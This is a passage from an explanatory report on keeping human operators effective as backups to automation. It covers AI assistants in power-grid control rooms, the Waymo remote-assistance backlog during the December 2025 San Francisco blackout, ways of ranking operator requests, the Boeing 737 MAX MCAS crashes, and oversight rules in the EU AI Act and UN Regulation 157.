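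But a ranked list also directs attention, and an operator who works down it all day may stop looking for problems that are not on it. Marot and colleagues want operators to be able to edit the list, partly to correct the software's selection. This helps only if operators notice that something is missing, which requires looking at the grid itself.

An interface could encourage them to do so. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways software can support people's learning. One, called mirroring, is to show people patterns in their own behaviour so that they become aware of their biases. In a control room, the software could show an operator that they have not looked at the northern region for two hours.

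Marot and colleagues present hypervision as a proposal and give no data from operators. They suggest measuring how well people perform with such assistants, how much people learn and how easy the assistants are to use, while also checking for over-reliance and loss of skill.

### GridOptions

TenneT already has an assistant called GridOptions in its control room. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, describe it as one of the first AI-based tools that a grid company has deployed. It checks up to 24 hours ahead for congestion (places where the grid cannot safely carry the expected flow) and recommends ways to prevent it.

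GridOptions searches for a varied set of good solutions and evaluates them on several goals at once. One plan might remove all the congestion with many switching actions, while another removes most of it with a single action. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that the tool gives evidence for and against each option instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They say this draws on the operator's expertise and helps keep the operator from relying on the tool too much or too little.

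There is some reason to expect this. An operator who weighs options does part of the deciding, and in the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people who kept some of that work understood more when the automation failed. But operators are still comparing only the options the tool has found, for problems it has forecast. To test the claim about reliance, researchers could give the tool a flawed forecast and count how many operators choose an option that depends on it.

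Viebahn and colleagues published a user-experience evaluation of the tool in 2025. Koster and colleagues cite it as an example of a formative usability evaluation, which designers use to improve an interface. A study like this can show what confuses operators and whether they find a tool helpful. To find out whether the tool improves operators' decisions, researchers also have to compare decisions made with and without it, scoring them by what happens on the grid.

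### Three time frames

Operators get advice from the GridOptions program but can't steer it, and Koster and colleagues wanted to go beyond that. They held two sessions in TenneT's control room, where senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. How the operators made decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. The day before, they have plenty of time but the forecasts conflict, whereas once a line is overloaded, they know the problem but have little time to solve it.

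The researchers therefore designed a different way of working for each time frame.

| Time frame | Uncertainty | Operator's part | Program's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day ahead | High | Looks for patterns across forecasts | Finds remedies for different forecasts | Sets of plans for different scenarios |
| Intraday | Medium | Weighs cost against risk and builds up a plan | Finds further steps that fit the plan so far | A set of plans to use in stages |
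| Real time | Low | Narrows the search and carries out the plan | Finds a remedy fast | One plan |

In the intraday example, the operator notices that most of the good solutions change the same substation in the same way. They keep that change and ask the program for the best second change. Some congestion remains, so they keep the second change too and ask for a third. The program then keeps checking the plan against new forecasts and alerts the operator if the plan stops working well enough.

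This could help keep operators in the loop, because they build the plan themselves and will probably remember why each step is there. When the alert arrives, it refers to a plan they already know, so they have less to work out. Both benefits are predictions from the earlier experiments, and Koster and colleagues did not test either one.

The real-time design seems less suited to an operator who is out of the loop. After a piece of equipment fails, the program reports how serious the situation is. The operator looks at the existing plans for such a failure, then requests a new calculation, setting a five-minute limit and choosing a region to focus on. Someone who has followed the grid all afternoon can choose the region well, but the operator at 5:40 might choose the wrong one and lose half of their ten minutes.

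The proposed interface puts all three time frames on one timeline, from the present to 48 hours ahead. The top panel shows expected congestion, the middle panel shows the plans the operator has chosen to keep, and the bottom panel shows the calculations they have asked for. The operator can still see the overview while working on a single problem. The study reports no test of this prototype with operators.

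### AI4REALNET and AINETUS

RTE and TenneT are partners in AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of just under 4 million euros, according to *AINETUS*, a set of slides by Bessa, the project's coordinator.

CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Union's summary of the work up to September 2025, lists software the project has built, including agents for power grids and railways, better simulators for all three fields, and a hypervision tool that shows operators recommendations and visualisations. The project also produced an evaluation framework with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for assessing whether AI systems are reliable, adaptable and efficient. Some of the framework's programs simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures so researchers can measure how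 well a system recovers. Other parts set out how to measure operators' workload, trust and experience of using the tools.

The project's measured results are mostly about the software. For example, CORDIS reports that an agent trained to imitate good decisions did better than agents trained by trial and error. It also says the human-centred measures will ensure that AI "augments human capability", but this is an aim. The summary describes methods for measuring workload and trust but gives no scores from operators. The 62 indicators can show whether an assistant improves safety only if somebody uses them to compare operators who have it with operators who don't.

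Much of the power-grid software has moved into AINETUS, an open-source project. Bessa lists "alarm functions" among its components. They include estimates of uncertainty, a program that tries to predict when an AI agent will fail, and a dashboard that explains the results. The operator's interface shows the grid, a history of events, risk notifications, and suggested actions.

The failure predictor addresses the same problem as the alerts in the grid competitions, and in both cases a good score would not show whether an operator could use the warning.

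Predicting an agent's failures also differs from sorting the many alarms that equipment sends to a control room. The *AINETUS* page of LF Energy, which hosts the project, lists "smart alarm management" only as a planned use. It gives congestion as the current focus and places the project at the "sandbox" stage. According to LF Energy, AINETUS improves operators' awareness of the situation and reduces their mental load, but the page gives no measurements of either.

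According to Bessa's slides, the project plans to combine the components on a machine at RTE in April 2026 and to release software in March 2026, September 2026 and March 2027. Once the parts work together, researchers could use the project's failure simulations to test for tunnelling. They could have the interface rank one problem at the top of the operator's list, simulate a more serious one that is missing from the list, and measure how long operators take to notice it. A second group would face the same two problems with an unranked display.

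## How can a few operators serve many machines at once?

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had hundreds of cars on the streets. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but by evening many had stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of junctions, and the company suspended its service. Some were waiting for a person to confirm that they could go, and there were far more requests than people to answer them.

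### Why the cars stopped

When a Waymo car's software can't confidently choose what to do, it sends a request to remote assistance, a pool of operators. An operator answers a question or suggests a path, then takes the next request, usually from a different car. Operators don't drive the cars remotely, and the software can reject their advice. Nobody watches a car continuously, so by design, an operator is out of the loop when a request arrives.

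Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes the software sends an operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet. The power cut caused a spike in requests, which created a backlog.

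Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's regulator that some signals were dark by noon, but its cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

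SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's percentage. It also reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

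Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* suspected at first that the cars had lost their cellular connection. In its filing, Waymo instead blames the number of requests. The late surge fits either Waymo's explanation or a network failure in the afternoon, and outsiders don't have the data to check.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started, which, on Waymo's timeline, was almost an hour before it did.

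Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An operator who answers a request from a car at the back of such a jam can't get it moving until someone frees the car in front. Smith suspects that companies are bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that they treat each car as independent of the others. He says this explanation is speculation about Waymo.

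### What the companies disclosed

At first Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled. Its representative told the regulator on 9 January that the information might be a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo published the number of stops three weeks later.

Waymo's *Advice, not control*, published in February 2026, reports that about 70 remote operators are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one operator for about 43 cars, though not all of the cars are on the road at once, and the figure may have been different in December. Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, an advocacy site, and the Chinese company Pony.ai reported one for every 20 in early 2025. Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio as evidence that Waymo's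 cars rarely need help.

That may be true on a normal day, but a ratio can't show whether 70 operators are enough unless we also know how often the cars send requests. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their cars do so, and all refused to answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by his office. At a city hearing in March, Waymo also declined to say how many operators it has per car in operation, how long stopped cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

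Waymo told the senator that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". It also said that a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to reach operators in the United States and 250 milliseconds to reach those abroad. These figures don't show how long a car waits when every operator is busy.

Waymo's letter to the senator also says that in the vast majority of cases, the car resolves its own question before an operator answers. But according to the January filing, a car that asks about a dark signal waits for the answer. This would explain why a fleet that can usually manage with slow answers, or none, needed fast ones that evening.

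### How a backlog forms

In an invented example, a fleet has 1,000 cars. Each car sends one request every two hours, and an operator needs 30 seconds to deal with it. The 500 requests an hour add up to 250 minutes of work, enough to keep about four operators busy, and the company puts six on duty to be safe. If requests arrive independently, a standard queueing formula predicts that about two thirds of them will get an operator immediately and that the average wait will be about five seconds.

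Then the power fails, and each moving car starts sending ten requests an hour. The full fleet would send 10,000 an hour, which would take 83 operators to answer. Six operators can answer only 720, so at first the backlog grows by 9,280 requests an hour.

The backlog cannot keep growing that fast, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. It levels off when the cars still moving send only as many requests as the operators can answer:

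moving cars × 10 = 720

At that point 72 cars are moving and 928 are waiting, each for about 77 minutes. The backlog builds quickly, and about 850 of the 1,000 cars have stopped within a quarter of an hour. Doubling the staff to 12 would eventually leave 856 cars waiting instead of 928.

The company could still publish an excellent average wait for the year. One two-hour power cut like this each year would add less than three seconds to that average, because the fleet sends more than four million requests on ordinary days.

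Average demand is therefore the wrong basis for deciding how many operators to employ. It works for problems that affect one car at a time, such as a badly parked van, because most of the other cars don't need help at that moment. But a power cut, flood or earthquake can leave hundreds of cars needing help with the same problem at once. Sharing operators between cities, as Waymo does, helps if only one city is affected. But if the operators take requests strictly in order, cars in the other cities will also have to wait.

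### Which car should come first?

When there are too many requests to handle at once, ranking them by the expected benefit of helping works better than first-come-first-served, which would put a car that is blocking an ambulance behind every car that asked earlier. The operator first helps the car with the highest c/t, where c is the harm the car does for each minute it stays stuck and t is the minutes of help it needs. Scheduling theorists call this the cμ rule, where μ is 1/t. It minimizes total harm when one operator faces a fixed set of independent requests.

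This rule can give surprising results. Suppose a car blocking an ambulance does 60 units of harm a minute and needs three minutes of help, while a car in a busy junction does 10 units a minute and needs only 20 seconds. Dividing harm per minute by minutes of help gives 20 for the first car and 30 for the second, so the operator should clear the junction first. The ambulance waits 20 seconds longer, but the total harm is 203 units rather than 213. The order depends on the harm values people have assigned, so anyone who finds it unacceptable probably thinks 60 is too low for an ambulance.

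It also assumes that a stuck car stays stuck until it gets help, although many recover on their own. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues allow for unaided recovery in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*. They treat the fleet as a "restless bandit", a mathematical problem of choosing which of many machines to attend to while the rest keep changing. Each robot works through a series of tasks and may get stuck on any of them. The method requires the probabilities that each robot will fail or recover, with and without help, and a measure of how bad each state is.

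A computer could in principle find the best choice for every possible condition of the fleet, but 20 robots with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ combined states. Dahiya and colleagues instead calculate a number for each robot separately, called the Whittle index. If the company had to pay for each use of an operator, a robot's index would be the price at which helping it now is exactly as good as leaving it alone for the moment. Operators then help the robots with the highest indexes.

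In a very simple case the index is easy to work out. Say that help frees a car immediately and for good, that a stuck car does h units of harm a minute, and that in any minute it has a chance r of freeing itself. Helping now costs the price λ. Waiting a minute costs h, and then λ as well if the car is still stuck. The two are equal when

λ = h + (1 − r) λ

which gives λ = h / r. A car that does 10 units of harm a minute but has a one in two chance of freeing itself gets an index of 20. A car that does only 3 units but has a one in 20 chance gets 60, so it comes first.

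Dahiya and colleagues found conditions under which the index gives a consistent ranking, and showed that many realistic problems meet them. In numerical simulations of both the robots and their operators, their rule came close to the best possible result and did better than other methods that can handle large fleets.

### Learning from people's choices

Both of these rules need someone to put a number on harm. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *Scaled Autonomy*, avoid this by learning from an operator. With only a few robots to look after, a person can see them all and choose sensibly which one to control. The researchers record these choices and fit a model that gives each robot a score u based on its situation. The probability that the person would choose robot i is

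exp(uᵢ) / sum of exp(u) over all the robots

If three robots score 2, 1 and 0, for example, the model predicts that the person would choose them 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time. In a fleet too large for anyone to track, the program scores every robot and passes the operator the one they would most likely have picked. Swamy and colleagues tested the method in simulation and with 12 people whose robots had to navigate a simulated environment, and found that it helped the participants. They also demonstrated it on real robots.

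Because the method learns from a person's choices, it also learns their mistakes. It also seems unlikely to learn about a blackout from choices made on uneventful days.

*Fleet-DAgger*, by Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), also aims to reduce how much help the robots need in future. Whenever a person takes control of a robot, the program records their actions and uses them to retrain the software that all the robots share. The best-performing version combines three signals to decide which robots get human help: whether a robot has already broken a constraint (by getting stuck, for example), how uncertain its software is, and how likely it seems to fail. The researchers judged methods by their return on human effort, which is roughly the fleet's performance per human action.

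In simulations with 100 robots, this version achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the methods it was compared with. That figure comes from the most favourable comparison, and trained programs stood in for the human supervisors. A smaller experiment used two remote people and four real robot arms, which pushed blocks.

Later work has dealt with some of the simplifications. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that can learn from supervisors who do the same task in different ways. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a program that predicts what will happen next and requests human help if it predicts a problem. The program adjusts its criteria as the robots improve, so that people get fewer requests.

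### The same methods in a power cut

None of these methods would have given Waymo more operators that evening. In the invented fleet, six people can answer 720 requests an hour whatever order they choose, and hundreds of cars will still be waiting. But the order would matter more than usual, because a good one could clear the ambulance's route in the first minute instead of the seventy-seventh.

To do that, the program needs to be told that there is an ambulance, and the car's own request may not include this. In San Francisco, information that should have moved a car to the front of the queue for help was stuck in a separate queue, for Waymo's first-responder hotline. The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that one was on hold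 for 53 minutes.

The estimates used in the ranking may also become wrong. A car that normally has a one in two chance of resolving its question within a minute may have almost no chance at a dark signal, if it has to wait for an operator. In the formula above, reducing r from one in two to one in 100 raises the index from 20 to 1,000. A program that still used the old figure would leave the car until last, as if it were about to drive away.

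Dahiya and colleagues assume that each robot works independently, and Swamy and colleagues put theirs in separate environments, so neither accounts for the problem Smith describes, in which one car blocks others. If six robotaxis stand in a line and each does the same harm, a rule that scores each car separately gives all six the same score. An operator who picks one at random has a one in six chance of starting with the car at the front. A program that added to each car's score the harm done by the cars stuck behind it would score the front car six times as high as the last. The program would need a continually updated map of which car is blocking which, but a company that knows the position of all its cars should be able to make one.

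### The time it takes to understand a new scene

Most of these methods also assume the operator can start helping immediately. In the driving experiments described earlier, people could take the wheel quickly without understanding the traffic. A remote operator faces a new scene with every request, perhaps hundreds of times in a shift.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008), estimates how many drones one person can manage. The usual calculation compared how long a drone can fly without attention with how long the operator needs to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell added the time drones spend waiting while the operator works out what is happening, deals with other drones or fails to notice that one needs help. Including this waiting time lowered the estimate by up to 67 percent, mainly because of lost situation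 awareness. Even when the drones were so automated that the operator only had to handle exceptions, allowing for lost awareness reduced the estimate by 36 percent.

A request queue removes part of this problem, because operators don't have to notice which car needs help. They still have to work out what is happening around it. If that takes an extra 15 seconds, each request in the invented fleet takes 45 seconds instead of 30. The six operators can then answer 480 requests an hour, and the number of cars still moving falls from 72 to 48.

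Operators lose time when they change what they are trying to do, as well as when they change where they look. In an experiment by Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman (2006), *Human control of multiple unmanned vehicles*, people controlling several simulated vehicles slowed down when they switched strategies. They slowed down less when they could give flexible instructions than when they had only fixed sequences of commands.

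A scheduler can account for the time an operator needs to switch between machines. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) describes a method for planning the order in which one supervisor visits robots on a simulated farm, including the travel time between them. The method finished the work sooner than simpler ones and took up less of the supervisor's time. For a remote operator, the equivalent of travel is the time needed to understand the next scene. Five cars at the same junction would take 225 seconds of operator time if five operators each had to work out the scene, but 165 seconds if one operator handled all five, although the last car would have to wait for the other four.

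The time it takes to understand a scene also depends on the machine. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 students and researchers to monitor a simulated self-driving car or a drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles closed in on it at almost the same time. They could approach the car from eight positions on the ground, and the drone from 14 positions at three heights. People rated their awareness lower and their workload higher for the drone, mostly because the scene demanded more and they understood it less well.

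People rated their own awareness higher with a vest that vibrated to show where hazards were than with screens alone, and the vest did not add to their workload. Both results held even when the screens were off. However, the ratings measured how aware people felt, which may differ from how much they knew. Each trial involved only one monitored vehicle, so the experiment did not test switching. It suggests that a company with several kinds of machine should not use one average handling time for all of them.

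Operators who are trying to be quick can also misread the scene. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote operator gave it incorrect information. The software's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the violation. It isn't clear why the operator made the mistake, but a company that measures its operators by speed, as Waymo partly does, has to watch for such errors.

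### Sending fewer requests

Six operators could manage the invented fleet during the power cut only if each car sent no more than about 0.7 requests an hour, instead of ten. No method of ranking requests can lower the rate that far, but changing when the cars ask for help could.

Waymo has taken this approach. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests about dark signals. In effect, one person answers the question once for hundreds of cars, but a mistake also spreads to all of them, and the old checks may have caught some real errors. Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests. In the invented fleet, requests jump from about eight a minute to 167, so even a simple count would reveal the problem within a minute or so. At the March hearing, the company said it had created a triage-type system for ranking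 operational problems, but it did not explain how the ranking works.

A company can also limit how many cars can send requests. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are and, if necessary, will bring in more operators, move work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Making fewer available is a milder version of the early suspension that Koopman recommended. It works best if the company starts before the queue forms, because refusing new passengers doesn't move cars that are already stuck in junctions.

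It also helps if a vehicle can wait for an operator out of the way of traffic. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if nobody responds when one of Aurora's self-driving trucks requests help, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A slow response then delays that truck rather than the traffic behind it. This is harder in a crowded city, where there may be nowhere to pull over, and a car that has stopped in a junction may need help to leave it.

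Flooding, like a power cut, can stop many cars at once. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during heavy rain after cars had stopped on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*. A blackout marker would not help a car decide whether it can drive through water.

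## What keeps a human backup effective?

Robotaxi companies, grid companies and airlines rely on people to step in when a machine reaches its limits. A company can check in advance whether those people have a realistic chance of succeeding, and it needs a different backup if they don't. A company that does rely on people still has to keep them alert, informed and in practice.

### A feasibility test

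A person can serve as a backup only if

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

A human backup needs enough time to act, along with the right information, skill and authority. The time available runs from the first sign of trouble the operator can perceive to the last moment when they can still prevent the harm. Extra time does not make up for a lack of authority, because an operator who isn't allowed to disconnect customers can't do so even with an hour to spare.

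Suppose the grid operator at 5:40 needs, on average, half a minute to notice the alert, four minutes to understand it, a minute and a half to choose a remedy and two minutes to carry it out. The total is eight minutes, and ten are available. But if the total varies between take-overs with a standard deviation of two minutes, and follows a bell curve, about one take-over in six will last more than ten minutes. The operator would have to be given almost 13 minutes for only one in 100 to finish too late.

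### The assumed pilot response to MCAS

Boeing made a similar estimate for the 737 MAX, and it was wrong. Two of these aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had MCAS, software that pushed the nose down during manual flight if the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading.

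Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on preliminary accident reports, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, counter it immediately with the normal controls and follow a memorised procedure. The procedure includes flipping two switches to cut electrical power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, the tail surface MCAS controlled. Because of these assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and carries less strict safety requirements.

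In a simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser the way MCAS would and tested how pilots responded, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that set off MCAS on the real flights. The sensor's false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about conflicting speeds and altitudes, so the crews faced a much harder problem than the one Boeing had tested.

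Even the easier problem could take pilots too long to handle. A 2020 report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose the movement and respond, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. According to CBS News, Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

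Slow reactions only partly explain the crashes. The Lion Air pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes. Each time, they raised the nose with the trim switches, and MCAS could start again five seconds later. They had minutes to act but lacked the information to understand what was happening, because Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

The day before, another crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told them to use the cutout switches. He may have found it easier to spot because he did not have to fly the aircraft. The captain reported several alerts afterwards but did not mention the switches, so the next crew never learned about the remedy.

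The Ethiopian Airlines crew did discuss the switches and apparently used them, but knowing the right step was not enough to save the flight. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Flight data suggest that they restored the power about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce when they assume that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked the US aviation regulator to develop proper methods for testing such assumptions. A grid company could test its own assumptions about operators by rehearsing the agent's failure with all the alarms it would set off, and by timing how quickly operators respond after watching the agent for hours.

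### When the operator cannot be the backup

If the feasibility test fails, the machine needs a fallback that works without the operator. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and stay off if they disagree. This works because the aircraft can finish the flight without MCAS.

Other fallbacks give the operator more time. In the grid example, a battery that can supply 100 megawatts for half an hour would keep both lines within their limits and extend the operator's time from ten minutes to 40. The company would have to keep 50 megawatt-hours in reserve, which it could otherwise use or sell.

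The agent could also have a default remedy, such as disconnecting just enough customers at 5:49 if the operator has not acted. The operator would then have nine minutes to find a better remedy, and a slow response would cause a small outage rather than a regional blackout. But the default has to be safe in the situation where it will be used. Stopping, for example, was not a safe default for the robotaxis in San Francisco's junctions.

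### Leaving decisions to the person

With intermediate automation, the machine proposes an action and the person approves or rejects it. This mainly helps with the loss of understanding that Endsley and Kiris found.

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) compared four ways of controlling a simulated chemical plant. Sixteen employees at Idaho National Laboratory had to keep seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within range. They worked by hand, with a program that proposed corrections, with a program they could put in charge of parts of the plant, or with full automation. Everyone used all four methods on each of four days, and pumps or their automatic controls failed about twice in each 20-minute session.

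The researchers recorded how many seconds per minute something was out of range. The figures for normal running come from the minute before an announced change in production.

| Arrangement | Normal running | Minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Program proposes, person approves | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Person delegates parts of the plant | 0.8 | 11.9 |
| Full automation | 0.2 | 16.7 |

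The order reverses after a fault, as the lumberjack claim predicts. The program that only made proposals lacked some of the benefit of full automation but avoided most of the harm.

These results provide rough values for the earlier formula, (1 − p) r > p f. Compared with the program that made proposals, full automation reduced the time out of range by 1.6 seconds in a normal minute and increased it by 9.7 seconds in a minute after a fault. If every second out of range does equal harm, full automation is better if fewer than about 14 percent of minutes follow a fault. If a second after a fault does 100 times as much harm, because it may lead to an accident, that threshold falls to about one minute in 600.

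It is less clear that people recovered faster because they understood more. Le Blanc and colleagues paused the simulation to ask participants what was out of range and what had happened recently. They scored near the maximum in every arrangement, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Only four of the 16 participants had worked as process operators, and failures were frequent, as they are in most laboratory studies.

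Sharing decisions with a computer also has drawbacks. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people performed significantly worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. An operator who gets dozens of sensible proposals a day may also start approving them without thinking.

### Handing work back

The machine can return whole tasks to the person from time to time instead of sharing every decision. Researchers call this adaptive automation if the machine decides when to hand over a task, and adaptable automation if the person does. Periods of manual work should reduce complacency and give people some practice.

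In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants in a flight simulation take back an automated monitoring task for one ten-minute block. Once the automation resumed, these participants caught more of its failures than those whose task had stayed automated. This is good evidence that a short period of manual work can restore attention, but it does not show how long the benefit would last in a control room.

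Letting operators choose what to delegate seems to work less well. When Le Blanc's participants could delegate parts of the plant, they rated this arrangement the most stable and least complex of the four, but they took longer to recover from faults than people who approved each proposal. Operators may well delegate the tasks they most need to practise.

Manual work also lowers performance while it lasts. If the participants had run the plant by hand for one hour in eight and left the rest to full automation, their time out of range in normal running would have risen from 0.2 to about 0.9 seconds per minute. A grid company could limit this effect by giving operators manual control of one region on a quiet afternoon. Returning work during an emergency would add to the operator's workload without providing the practice.

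### Practice and drills

Operators need drills to counter the loss of skill, because routine manual work does not prepare them for failures they have never seen. Le Blanc's participants had to run the plant for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before the experiment began, but they still improved with practice. Their average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 seconds on the fourth.

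Drills can also become too familiar. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested airline pilots on emergencies they had practised many times. The pilots responded quickly and correctly when the emergencies came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. A pilot who passes the annual check may therefore still respond poorly to the same emergency when it comes unexpectedly.

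A useful grid drill would vary the fault and the time, and sometimes have the agent report that all is well while a line overloads. The company would have to pay for simulator time and extra staff to cover the shift. It is unclear how often operators need such drills, but Mengelkoch's pilots lost much of their skill with procedures in four months, so once a year is probably not often enough.

### Showing intentions and limits

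Operators can lose track of an automated system because it does not show what it is doing or what it can no longer do. Designers call the remedy transparency. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies on autonomous ships, which people may supervise from shore. They recommend displays that show risks and the reasons for a decision, and that explain more or less depending on the operator's state.

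For the grid operator, one line of text on the main map might be enough: "Fourth route in use since 2:00. No remedy left if a line fails."

The 737 MAX was supposed to have an alert of this kind, which would tell pilots that the two sensors disagreed. According to the House committee's report, the alert did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning this. The alert would have pointed closer to the cause than the others did, but it would also have added to the number of alerts pilots had to handle. The NTSB therefore asked for systems that show pilots which action to take first.

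The evidence for transparency is hard to separate from the evidence for other remedies. Le Blanc's program showed how soon a value would go out of range, and people who used it recovered faster than people with full automation. But the program's users also made the decisions, which may have helped more than the display did. Long explanations take time to read, and a convincing one can make an operator trust a wrong decision.

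### Watching the operator

A machine can also monitor its operator's attention and detect when they are asleep or looking away, although the camera in the San Antonio crash did not detect that the driver was distracted.

More sensors help somewhat. The sensors that Smith and colleagues used did not help with comprehension, but they accounted for 36 percent of the variation in people's overall awareness scores. A smaller set could account for about as much.

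Smith and colleagues suggest that the machine could use its estimate of the operator's awareness to hand work back as awareness falls, but take work over if awareness becomes critically low. An error near that threshold could therefore make the machine hand over work when it should take it over, or the reverse. Constant monitoring also intrudes on operators' privacy, and those who know that a camera scores their gaze may learn to look in the right places without paying attention.

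### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include safety components used to manage road traffic or supply electricity, gas, heating or water. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

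An agent that reroutes power would probably count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it without being necessary for it to work, so a company could try to argue that an agent that runs the grid doesn't qualify.

The rules cover information, skill and authority, but they do not require anyone to measure whether an overseer can notice a fault and correct it in time. Wilson and colleagues write that it is not yet legally clear what effective oversight means under Article 14. A stop function would not help much at 5:40, because stopping the agent would leave the two lines as heavily loaded as before.

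The duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that already have their own safety rules.

UN Regulation 157 is much more specific. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a take-over request, and keeps driving. If the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, the car slows to a stop, though it can begin stopping sooner after a severe failure. For an event it can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the system must issue the demand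 early enough to stop in time if nobody responds. It must also check that the driver is in the seat, belted and showing signs of responsiveness, such as blinking and head movements.

The regulation provides a fallback for a driver who does nothing, but less protection against one who grabs the wheel without understanding the traffic, because taking over switches off the system that was driving safely. The approval tests examine the car and do not require a sample of ordinary drivers to show that they can take over well in ten seconds. The many crashes in Schnebelen's experiment suggest this is worth testing.

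### Overseeing software agents

People now supervise software agents as well as the automated systems that drive cars or distribute power. These agents use language models to carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing a company's software, and often stop to ask for approval. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents this way wears down the abilities people need to do it.

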